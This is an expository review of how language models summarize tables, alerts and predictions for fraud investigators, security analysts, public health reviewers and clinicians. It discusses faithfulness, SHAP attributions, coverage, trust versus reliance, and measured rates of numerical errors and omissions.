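# Data summaries written by language models for expert readers: faithfulness, trust and reliance

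## What a written data summary is and what makes it faithful

A data summary is a short text in which a language model reports the contents of a table, an alert or a prediction. Its readers include fraud investigators, security analysts, clinicians and epidemiologists, who base their decisions partly on it. The task belongs to data-to-text generation, a branch of natural language generation. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish the field by its non-linguistic input, such as sensor readings, database records and numerical results.

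Several steps lie between the source data and the expert's decision, and an error can enter at any of them. The source data are the records, alert fields or model outputs that the summary is supposed to report. In the simplest chain, a language model summarizes them directly. Often, a predictive model first turns the records into a score or forecast, an explanation method calculates how much each input affected the result, and the language model then puts this into prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, built one of these longer chains for household electricity consumption. Their predictive model forecast a week's consumption from the seven previous weeks, the week number and the count of public holidays. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 then wrote up to six bullet points about each forecast. The readers in that experiment were LLM judges, which are language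 models that score a text or stand in for a human reader. In practice, the chain ends with a person who has to close an alert, call a customer or change a treatment.

### A flagged card payment

An invented case makes the steps concrete. A bank's fraud system flags a card payment of €1,840. The customer's payments average €92, so this one is 20 times the usual amount. It came from a new device, it was one of three payments within ten minutes, and the account is six years old. The predictive model gives the payment a fraud score of 0.81, and the bank sends anything above 0.70 to an investigator, who sees the record together with this text:

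> The payment of €1,840 scored 0.81, above the threshold of 0.70. The amount is 20 times the customer's average of €92 and raised the score most. A new device and three payments within ten minutes also raised it. The account is six years old, which lowered the score slightly.

The phrase "raised the score most" is based on feature attributions, numbers that measure how far each input pushed the model's prediction up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for calculating them. SHAP's feature attributions and a base value add up to the prediction. The base value is what the model would predict with no information about this payment.

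| Part of the score | What the record contains | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | – | 0.10 |
| Amount | €1,840, against an average of €92 | +0.34 |
| Device | new | +0.22 |
| Rapid payments | three within ten minutes | +0.19 |
| Account age | six years | −0.04 |
| **Fraud score** | | **0.81** |

The base value and the feature attributions add up to the prediction: 0.10 + 0.34 + 0.22 + 0.19 − 0.04 = 0.81. In general, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the base value and every other φ is the attribution of one feature. Lundberg and Lee call this exact match local accuracy.

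To find the attributions, SHAP in effect reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes at each step. The order matters because features can interact. If the model reacts more strongly to a new device when the amount is also large, the device gets a larger attribution when it is revealed after the amount than before it. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order (24 for four features). Lundberg and Lee showed, building on older results from cooperative game theory, that only one way of dividing up a prediction satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

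Exact calculation is hard for many models, so practical versions approximate, sometimes by assuming that the features vary independently. That assumption may well be false for large amounts and new devices. The +0.34 also describes only the model's arithmetic, and is not by itself evidence that large payments tend to be fraudulent.

### Three questions about one text

An attribution narrative is a text that puts feature attributions into words. The investigator's text is partly an attribution narrative and partly a plain report of the record, so asking whether it is "accurate" combines three questions: whether the text matches the data, whether it matches the reasons for the model's output, and whether that output is correct.

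A summary is faithful when the source data supports everything it states. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) works with a logical version of this definition, in which a text is free of hallucination if it must be true whenever the input is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides failures into intrinsic ones, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which add something the input does not contain. "The amount is 30 times the average" would be intrinsic because it contradicts the record, while "The customer has recently been abroad" would be extrinsic because the record contains nothing about travel.

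The ratio of 20 is not in the record, but the summary can state it because €1,840 divided by €92 is 20. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) make this a requirement in *EpiNarrate*, a system that writes summaries of epidemic projections for epidemiologists and policymakers. For each numerical claim, a computation on the data must reproduce the stated value. A numerical claim here is one statement of a quantity, comparison or ranking that someone can check against the source data. Vaguer wording is harder to test this way. van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees, and "an unusually large payment" raises the same difficulty. The claim "there is an 81% chance of fraud" is a harder case, although it looks like a restatement of the score. It holds only if about 81 of every 100 payments with that score turn out to be fraudulent, and the record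 does not contain that information.

Suppose instead that the text gave the account's age correctly as six years but added that this raised the score. The text would then be right about the customer but wrong about the model. Comparing it with the SHAP table would reveal the mistake, but not whether the table itself describes the model well. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), who had language models write narratives from SHAP tables in *How good is my story?*, note that a narrative faithful to the table is faithful to the model only if the table is, and they point to published criticisms of SHAP.

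As instructed, their language models also added their own reasons. One narrative about a model that predicted football's Man of the Match award included the statement that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance. The equivalent for the card payment would be "fraudsters often use new devices". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues treat such additions as assumptions and assess their plausibility separately from faithfulness. Under the strict definition, the additions are unsupported even if they are sensible, and the investigator cannot tell from the prose alone which sentences came from the table.

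Now suppose that the customer has moved house, bought a new phone and spent the evening ordering furniture from three shops, so the payment is genuine. Every figure in the investigator's text is still correct, and so is its account of what drove the score, assuming that the SHAP table is sound. The text is faithful to the data and to the model's reasons, but the model's prediction is wrong. Better writing would not have helped, because the record contains nothing that distinguishes these purchases from fraud.

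The source data can also be wrong, and language models mostly report wrong data as faithfully as correct data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models sets of one to nine facts to write out. Some sets were true, and in others the researchers had swapped in wrong names, places or dates. An LLM judge, which they had compared with their own annotations, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for false ones. For the two largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92.

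In one exception, Llama 4 Scout was given a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote 1620, the historical date. The sentence was true, but it was a faithfulness error because it didn't match the record. A model that corrected an odd figure in a fraud alert without saying so might remove the anomaly the investigator was looking for.

### Coverage, trust and reliance

A text can be faithful in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. Coverage is the share of the facts the reader needs that the summary contains. Suppose the investigator needs five facts: the amount against the average, the device, the rapid payments, the account's age, and the score against the threshold. Without its last sentence, the example text would still be faithful, but it would cover only four of the five and omit the account's age, the only fact in the customer's favour. That fact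 is also the most likely to be lost when features are chosen by how much they moved the score rather than by what the investigator needs to judge the payment. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the language model only the four features with the largest attributions. In the example, a cut-off of three would exclude the account's age, which has an attribution of −0.04.

A summary has to leave some data out. According to Datta and colleagues, a moderately sized set of epidemic projections combines scenarios, outcomes, age groups, regions, weeks and levels of uncertainty into well over a million values. Van Deemter therefore requires only that a summary include the most important parts of its input, but also points out that readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, people will infer that none is coming. Which facts matter also depends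 on the reader. Gatt and Krahmer cite work on newborns in intensive care in which the same data can produce different texts for a doctor, a nurse and a parent.

Faithfulness and coverage describe the text, while trust and reliance describe the person reading it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, while reliance shows in whether the investigator blocks the card. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to show that a person can have one without the other. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the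 best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated only moderately with how far they followed an AI system's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how far they followed it. People with lower trust scores used the underlying evidence more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

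Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) concludes from a review of 22 experiments that high trust does not prove appropriate reliance, since people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so this literature is only indirect evidence about investigators and clinicians.

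Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing what people would have decided without the advice. Two investigators might both block the furniture payment, though one had meant to release it before reading the text and the other would have blocked it anyway. The customer is equally inconvenienced, but the text changed only the first investigator's decision. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide before and after seeing the advice, and exclude cases in which the person and system agreed from the start. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, would count both investigators as over-relying.

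A data summary may contain no advice, which adds a complication. The example text never recommends blocking the card. An investigator who acts on it relies both on the text as a report of the record and on the score as a judgement about the payment. In the furniture case, only the text deserved that reliance.

### From templates to language models

Computer programs wrote data summaries long before language models did. When a minor earthquake struck near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* published a report within three minutes because a program inserted the incoming measurements into a template. Gatt and Krahmer list many similar programs, including ones for financial reports, weather forecasts for offshore oil platforms and summaries of patient data.

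The more elaborate systems split the work into six tasks: choosing the information, ordering it, grouping it into sentences, choosing words, deciding how to refer to things, and making the sentences grammatical. For the card payment, a template would have a gap for the ratio and another for the average, and ordinary code would do the division. A wrong figure could come only from wrong data or a programming mistake. Van Deemter remarks that evaluators of rule-based systems sometimes took truthfulness for granted.

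Neural systems then learned the whole process of turning records into text from paired examples, and large language models removed most of the need for examples. These systems could write natural, varied prose without hand-written rules for each new kind of table. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) lists precision and control over the output as strengths of the older rule-based method.

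In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024), fifteen annotators marked omissions, additions and repetitions in 30 short texts from each of 15 systems. The three rule-based systems averaged 32 errors, ten neural systems trained for the task averaged 43, and two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, averaged 48. Two thirds of GPT-3.5's errors were additions. But the system with the fewest errors, 25, was a neural one that human raters had also found more fluent than any of the rule-based systems.

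Those two language models are long out of date. In the tests by Kochelka and colleagues, the largest models invented information in fewer than 1% of their outputs and left out facts in fewer than 1%, as counted by an LLM judge. But the inputs were small, and faithfulness fell as the number of facts grew. Van Deemter argues that readers are more likely to take a falsehood seriously when it is well written.

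Some researchers have since returned to rules. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language models write a Python program that generates the texts, and a person can read and change that program. It is less fluent than neural models but hallucinates less. It can still produce non-factual statements, and its developers advise thorough testing before deployment.

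## How security, fraud and public health teams use the summaries

Security analysts, fraud analysts and public health data reviewers all face more flagged items than they can examine closely, and most of those items turn out to be harmless. They can use a data summary to choose which records to examine, or they can decide from the summary alone. An error does more damage in the second case, because the reader never sees the record that would have exposed it. Readers may use the same summary either way, depending on how much time they have and how easily they can reach the source data.

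### Closing a security alert

A security operations centre monitors an organization's networks and computers for attacks. Detection software raises alerts around the clock, and a first-line analyst has to work out whether each is an intrusion or a harmless event that matched a rule. Real attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

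*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month study in which two of the researchers worked as first-line analysts at a large university's security centre. For a typical alert, the analyst checks whether outside services list an internet address as malicious, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted it, identifies that device and finds its owner. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding how to close the ticket takes a small part of the time, but the analyst is responsible for that decision even when software helped.

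The researchers built an assistant that runs these lookups with a language model and drafts the report for the ticket. Experienced analysts could use it on live alerts during the last four months, and they reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easily analysts could check the drafts. The assistant presented its evidence in the format of a manual report and, after analysts gave feedback, added screenshots of the pages it had consulted so that readers could see the source data. The tickets don't show how often analysts looked at that data, because a ticket would be the same whether the analyst checked every screenshot or pasted the draft unread.

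Summaries drafted by language models need checking. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries were more readable and consistent, and the analysts had less work.

### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

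*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organizations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three specialists who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. Each participant listed possible uses, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

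Reporting and summarizing did well on that grid. Participants called incident reports tedious, and one engineer's centre moved from testing automated report text to using it in production during the study. Almost all found language models helpful for condensing threat intelligence, the large amount of information about attackers and their methods that arrives each day, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

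One common reason was that general-purpose models lack information about the organization. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The alert record doesn't include the backup schedule, so even a faithful summary of the record could mislead the analyst, as with the furniture purchases.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, and most participants attributed it to people rather than technology. Under time pressure, analysts accept the model's output as a shortcut, and fatigue leaves them less able to question it. Analysts with little expertise trust it more than senior colleagues do. Analysts also feel less accountable for a decision when they share it with a system. Participants added that models can give coherent explanations for wrong answers, and that people check less as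 they get used to the tool. One manager described how people skip the review once because the tool has worked well, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check.

Some participants thought that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output, while others thought that models help junior staff most. If both are right, the staff who benefit most cannot reliably check the output.

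Participants most feared missing an attack. False alarms have long been the main complaint in this work, but an analyst can check and discard one, whereas an attack wrongly labelled "harmless" leaves an intruder in the network. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants therefore wanted models to raise the alarm when in doubt. In a centre where nearly every alert is already harmless, that would mean more work for tired analysts. False alarms also do more harm once they trigger an action, such as blocking a business partner or isolating a critical server. Participants disagreed about how much harm. One analyst thought acting late was the bigger risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

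These are the opinions of volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and over-reliance was one of five risks the researchers asked them to rate. But a log of actual use is consistent with them. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. According to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, the analysts worked in the Irish and Canadian centres of the security firm eSentire and used ChatGPT-4. They mostly asked for help understanding what they were looking at, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

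Thurner and colleagues report that about 31% of the queries were about understanding commands. An analyst who asks what a command does already has it on screen, so the model's text helps the analyst read the source data rather than replacing it. But the log comes from a single company, and the questions alone are not enough to judge whether the answers were right.

### Microsoft's trial of its own product

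Microsoft tested its security assistant, Copilot for Security, on 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals that winter (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*). A random half of each group used Microsoft's monitoring software with Copilot, and the other half used it without. The test environment contained two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one with a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and wrote an incident summary, and those with Copilot could paste in its summary unchanged. Security experts had picked 15 key facts that a summary should contain, and an LLM judge counted how many each summary included.

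| Average score out of 15 | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts in the summary, novices | 10.61 | 5.89 |
| Key facts in the summary, professionals | 6.95 | 4.67 |
| Multiple-choice questions, novices | 9.67 | 7.15 |
| Multiple-choice questions, professionals | 9.74 | 9.07 |

The count of key facts measures coverage, not faithfulness, because Edelman and colleagues did not ask the LLM judge to look for unsupported claims. A summary with ten key facts would have scored the same whether or not it also contained three invented claims. Professionals included fewer key facts than novices, both with and without the assistant, perhaps because they wrote more briefly. If so, the count may be a poor measure of how useful a summary is to a colleague.

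The multiple-choice questions come closer to testing what people understood. With Copilot, novices improved by 35% on these questions and professionals by only 7%. On the questions about the facts of the incident, professionals scored almost the same with Copilot (3.13 out of 5) as without it (3.15). Professionals finished the tasks a little under a quarter faster with Copilot, after an adjustment for accuracy, but they worked without their usual tools. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do and that real work would do so less closely.

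Novices thought that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer. The gap was small partly because many in that group gave up. People's sense of time saved is therefore a weak measure. In the university study, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. This estimate has a similar weakness, because the time for manual work comes from the analysts' own reports.

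Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* uses the trial of professionals to promote the product. Randomization makes the comparison between the groups fair, but Microsoft chose the tasks and the scoring.

### Judging a payment in seconds

Fraud analysts have even less time. Feliciano, Costa and colleagues (2024) watched eleven of them work in one-hour sessions before designing an interface for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, described in *Show Me What's Wrong!*. When an automated system flags a payment, the analyst has seconds to decide whether it is fraudulent. Analysts search tables containing hundreds or thousands of data points, one subject at a time, such as the customer, past alerts or the person at the other end of the payment. They compare the flagged payment with the customer's earlier behaviour.

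The interface shows six subjects as icons and puts a red circle around any that look risky. Clicking an icon opens a short text and a set of charts, and the original table is still available below.

A language model writes the text without templates. In Feliciano and colleagues' version, rules written by experts first determine which subjects look risky. A program then puts the data and the rules' results into a prompt, and the language model turns them into a paragraph with the suspicious parts in red. If a separate detector finds made-up content, the analyst sees "Summary not available" instead. Feliciano and colleagues intend this to keep false statements off the screen, but they report no error rate for the summaries or the detector.

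Seven of the eleven analysts tried the interface on synthetic transactions while thinking aloud, and all seven were interested in adopting it. One said that it was possible to grasp the data "in a matter of two seconds" and to classify the alert almost immediately. Analysts looked no further when the text answered all their questions. Two worried that the highlights and summaries might bias the analysis. The study did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were right.

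In this design, the red circle draws the analyst's attention, and the analyst may stop searching after reading the paragraph. That works as long as the rules cover the fraud. If a new kind of fraud matched no rule, nothing would appear in red, and the analyst would have little reason to open the table.

In *FAA Framework*, Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues (2025) go further and have GPT-4o carry out the investigation. The model plans a step, writes and runs code to query the payment records, interprets the results and any charts, and repeats this until it has enough evidence. It then writes a full account and cuts it down to the evidence it rates as most important. Another call to the model uses this shorter report to give a verdict of fraudulent or legitimate, which Feedzai's interface leaves to the analyst. The analyst can follow the steps on screen, but someone who reads only the report sees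 only the evidence the model selected.

Shuster and colleagues tested the system on 500 synthetic payments, half of them fraudulent. The reported scores for one of the two datasets imply that the system missed four of every 250 fraudulent payments and wrongly labelled six of every 250 genuine ones as fraud. Real queues usually contain a far smaller share of fraud. If 50 of 1,000 alerts were fraudulent, a system with the same error rates would catch 49 of them and wrongly label about 23 genuine payments as fraud, so almost a third of the payments it labelled as fraud would be genuine. An LLM rather than a fraud analyst rated the quality of the evidence.

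Besides the immediate harm of a missed fraud or a wrongly blocked card, mistakes can have effects after the case closes. Shuster and colleagues point out that managers, police and lawyers also use investigation reports. Companies usually train their detection systems on case outcomes too, so a wrong verdict that an analyst accepts can become training data for the next model.

### Reviewing public health data

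Three reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, which collects health data from across the United States, monitor up to five million data points a day. In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues divide this work into finding an unexpected value, putting it in context, and deciding whether to continue reviewing.

An unexpected value may be the start of an outbreak or a reporting error. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sharp rise in hospitalizations that looks like an outbreak, but that a reviewer might trace to a new policy on how hospitals record them. Unnoticed errors can distort later analysis. In one case, false spikes in case counts skewed the forecasts of several institutions. Missed outbreaks are the greater worry, and public health officials particularly feared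 that an automated system would overlook regions with small populations.

Conventional alerts did not help much because the systems the group tried produced tens of thousands of them. The group's current system instead ranks data series by how far they depart from expectations. Reviewers can open each row to see a map and a line plot, to which they can add the surrounding state or neighbouring counties. They then record the type of event, its severity and whether the flagged point was the real source. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast with this system as with the earlier dashboard, which they had searched by hand. They also spent more time on each row as the developers added filters and context.

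Reviewers have no quota, so they stop when the rows no longer seem worth their time. Joshi and colleagues warn that people may anchor on the ranking and give up for the day after several dull rows, even if an important event is further down. They think unreviewed events are a more likely problem than misjudged ones.

The deployed system ranks and plots the data but does not write about it. A language model could help with the second action by gathering and describing the context for a flagged value: what neighbouring counties show, whether the provider has revised the figures, and whether deaths followed cases. Its text would also have to cover nearby data points, because in about 14% of the events that reviewers evaluated, the cause was one of those and not the flagged value. A summary of the flagged value alone, even a faithful one, could keep a reviewer from noticing the cause in those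 events.

A language model could also write summaries after the review. Reviewers already write short notes that combine several events, for instance that counties in Puerto Rico were seeing repeated spikes in respiratory illness. Joshi and colleagues list automated event summaries for officials and other outside readers as future work, and the EpiNarrate system already writes similar texts about epidemic projections. Officials and other outside readers want a person to have verified everything they receive. They would probably read the text instead of opening the plots, so the reviewer would be the last person able to check it against the data.

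## How summaries misstate figures or leave them out

An investigator who decides from the summary alone can catch an error only if something in the text gives it away. Some errors do, while others leave a text that reads perfectly well. The text about the €1,840 card payment could go wrong in six ways:

| Kind of error | Faulty text | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "the payment of €1,480" | €1,840 |
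| Wrong calculation | "twelve times the usual amount" | €1,840 ÷ €92 = 20 |
| Wrong comparison or period | "three payments within ten days" | three within ten minutes |
| Reversed direction | "a score of 0.81, below the threshold" | a threshold of 0.70 |
| Unsupported cause | "the payments came quickly because a thief has the card" | nothing about theft |
| Omission | no mention of the account's age | six years |

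A summary contradicts the record when it gets a value, calculation, comparison or direction wrong, and it adds to the record when it states an unsupported cause. A model also produces a wrong value when it "corrects" an implausible figure without flagging the change, and a narrative that explains feature attributions can reverse the sign of one. An omission neither contradicts the record nor adds to it, but it means the summary covers less of the record.

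An investigator can easily catch the wrong ratio if the text also gives €1,840 and €92, by dividing one by the other. A score described as "below the threshold" contradicts the alert, because the bank sends investigators only payments that score above 0.70. But €1,480 looks as plausible as €1,840, so the investigator can catch that mistake only by checking the record.

The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its harm. A payment of twelve times the usual amount would look suspicious too, so that mistake would probably not change the decision. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) classifies mistakes made by language models that trace faults in cloud computing from alerts. Its example of an arithmetic mistake is a reported 200% increase in the error rate when the correct figure is 20%, and it rates severity by how many of the model's hypotheses a mistake affects. By that standard,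 the two most serious errors in the card example contain no wrong figure. In one, the summary states a cause without evidence, and so settles whether a thief has the card, which is the question the investigator has to answer. In the other, it leaves out the account's age, the only fact in the customer's favour.

### Where figures go wrong

To write a correct figure, a model has to find the right cells, do the right arithmetic and compare the right things. Small models often fail at the first step. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted the responses in which a model cited a table value wrongly or skipped a row it needed. On one set of questions about tables, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made at least one of these errors in 35.5% of its responses. The rate fell to 16.2% at 4 billion parameters and 14.0% at 8 billion.

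Model size is a much weaker predictor of such errors across model families. On the same questions, gpt-oss-20b made them in 5.7% of its responses and Llama 4 Scout in 46.5%. Error rates also varied with the material. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an error rate of 33.6% on financial questions and 18.5% when it described tables. Telling it not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything only lowered its rate on the original questions from 14.0% to 12.5%. The final answer was still right in nearly half of the flawed responses to those questions, so a test that scores only answers would have missed those errors. An LLM judge counted the errors, and a manual check put its accuracy at about 93%.

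A text can also cite only real values and still be false. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open-weight models write statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no" about synthetic tables of 15 rows. At least 96% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table, but many of them were untrue. People who checked the statements for 30 tables per model judged this share to be true:

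| Model | True statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97% |

In each family the larger model did better, but the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model easily beat a Llama model more than three times its size. Unlike the Llama models, the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer, but the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the families. A fraud summary could contain the same kind of error. For example, "Most of the customer's payments are close to €92" may well be false even though €92 is the correct average, because a few large payments can raise the average when most payments are small.

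In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) gave six open models Wikipedia tables about recent events, so that the models could not have memorized the contents. Crowd workers marked errors in the statements that four of the models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, wrote about the tables. On a set of tables spread evenly over sport, politics, culture and other topics, they marked 30 to 38 incorrect or misleading passages per 100 statements, depending on the model. Statements that involved numerical operations tended to be less accurate than those that only restated a fact.

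The models also made claims that went beyond the data in a table. One table listed only the awards won by the film *Bird*, but a model wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film at the festival. Similarly, a record of one customer's payments can't show that a payment was the bank's largest that day.

A finer ranking of operations is less certain. Negative statements ("Team A never played Team B") and statements about all items scored lowest, but the scores came from an automatic metric that hardly agreed with the crowd workers (a correlation of 0.11). Error counts can also mislead, because models can avoid errors by attempting less. The crowd workers marked 226 incorrect passages for the new tables and 300 for older tables with the same mix of topics. Onderková and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models choosing simpler statements for the new tables, such as "France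 is in qualifying group D". A fraud summary that mentioned the new device but left out the ratio would contain fewer errors but be less useful.

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude 5 and GPT 6. The models write database queries rather than prose, but many summaries depend on such queries. Claude 5 chose the wrong aggregation, such as a sum instead of an average, in 8.6% of its queries, and GPT 6 did so in 4.6%. Both more often left out a dimension that the question required, such as a region or a year (19.0% for Claude 5 and 17.7% for GPT 6), so they had more trouble deciding what to compare than how to calculate it. For the card payment, "the customer's average" could cover purchases in shops or online, over the past month or the past year, and each choice would give a different ratio.

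A model can still misstate a result when its query has retrieved the right data. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from large databases. One of the system's developers checked 50 of its numerical claims by hand. None of the queries had retrieved substantively wrong data, but five of the claims misstated the result they cited. At that 10% error rate, 41% of texts with five claims would contain at least one such error if errors were independent.

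Error rates look much worse when counted per report than per claim. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of reports written from tables, found made-up or wrong numbers in 38.5% of 200 manually checked reports. Another 14% confused one table with another, most often with interlinked financial statements. In 12.5%, the analysis was incomplete or wrong because the table was too large for the model to process.

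### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reader can check a suspicious statement by looking for the matching entry in the record, but an omission leaves no statement to check. Finding one takes most of the work the summary was supposed to save. As Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) describe in *OmitEHR*, the reader has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter, and then check whether the summary contains them.

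Harmful omissions are even harder to find because almost everything a good summary leaves out is left out for good reason. In the 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied, the notes averaged 580 sentences per stay. Clinicians' own summaries directly included about 6% of those sentences and indirectly reflected another 31%, so they left out hundreds. Judgments about which facts matter also differ. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details and agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A written rubric greatly improved agreement between models.

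In their main experiment, Fox and colleagues used pairs of notes about medical consultations. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a single planted error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. Eight designs of LLM judge scored the notes. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when distinguishing intact notes from those with added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact.

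People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. But a physician reviewing a note for errors is better placed to notice an omission than a fraud investigator who has seconds to decide and may never open the record. Repetition in clinical notes also offers some protection. In the intact notes, 32% of the facts Fox and colleagues traced appeared in more than one place. A four-sentence fraud alert has no such repetition. If the alert omits the account's age, the remaining sentences still fit together, and the investigator would have to think to ask about it unprompted.

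### What clinicians find in summaries of medical records

Among expert settings, medicine has the best measurements, because clinicians have checked or rated hundreds of summaries of medical records. These records combine tables, such as laboratory results and medication lists, with free-text notes. Most of the errors clinicians report concern findings, treatments and plans rather than arithmetic, so the evidence is stronger on omissions and unsupported statements than on miscalculated figures.

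In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize physicians' notes from 100 emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the original note.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a statement that contradicts the note | 10% | 36% |
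| a statement with no basis in the note | 42% | 64% |
| an omission of a relevant fact | 47% | 50% |
| no error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

These results are for 2023 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between the two models is still informative, because GPT-4 contradicted the note far less often than its predecessor but left out relevant facts almost as often.

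The number of unsupported statements is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes and 15 of GPT-4's 48 unsupported statements filled the resulting gaps. Another 11 invented follow-up appointments with specialists. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination (13), followed by imaging results (8). In one case, GPT-4 reported a positive result for an eye-movement examination used to look for stroke when the result was negative.

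An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 filled a gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", although the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

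Omissions were also a main safety concern in Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. Ordinary code copied laboratory results, vital signs and medications into each note, and a specially trained version of Llama 2 wrote the narrative. Three emergency physicians rated the notes for 50 patients. They found incorrect content at a rate of 9.6% in the generated notes, compared with 2.0% in notes written by physicians. In 13 of 150 ratings of the generated notes, they judged that missing information could create a risk at the second most serious of five levels, and in 11 that faulty logic could do so. No physician's note received such a rating for either problem. The five invented statements posed little or no risk.

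The largest of these comparisons, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), used 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025 at a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system, wrote the other. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was the model's. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the model and 5.0 for physicians. Correctness was similar, with a median of 5.0 for both, and the model's summaries were more concise. Both clinicians trusted the model's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

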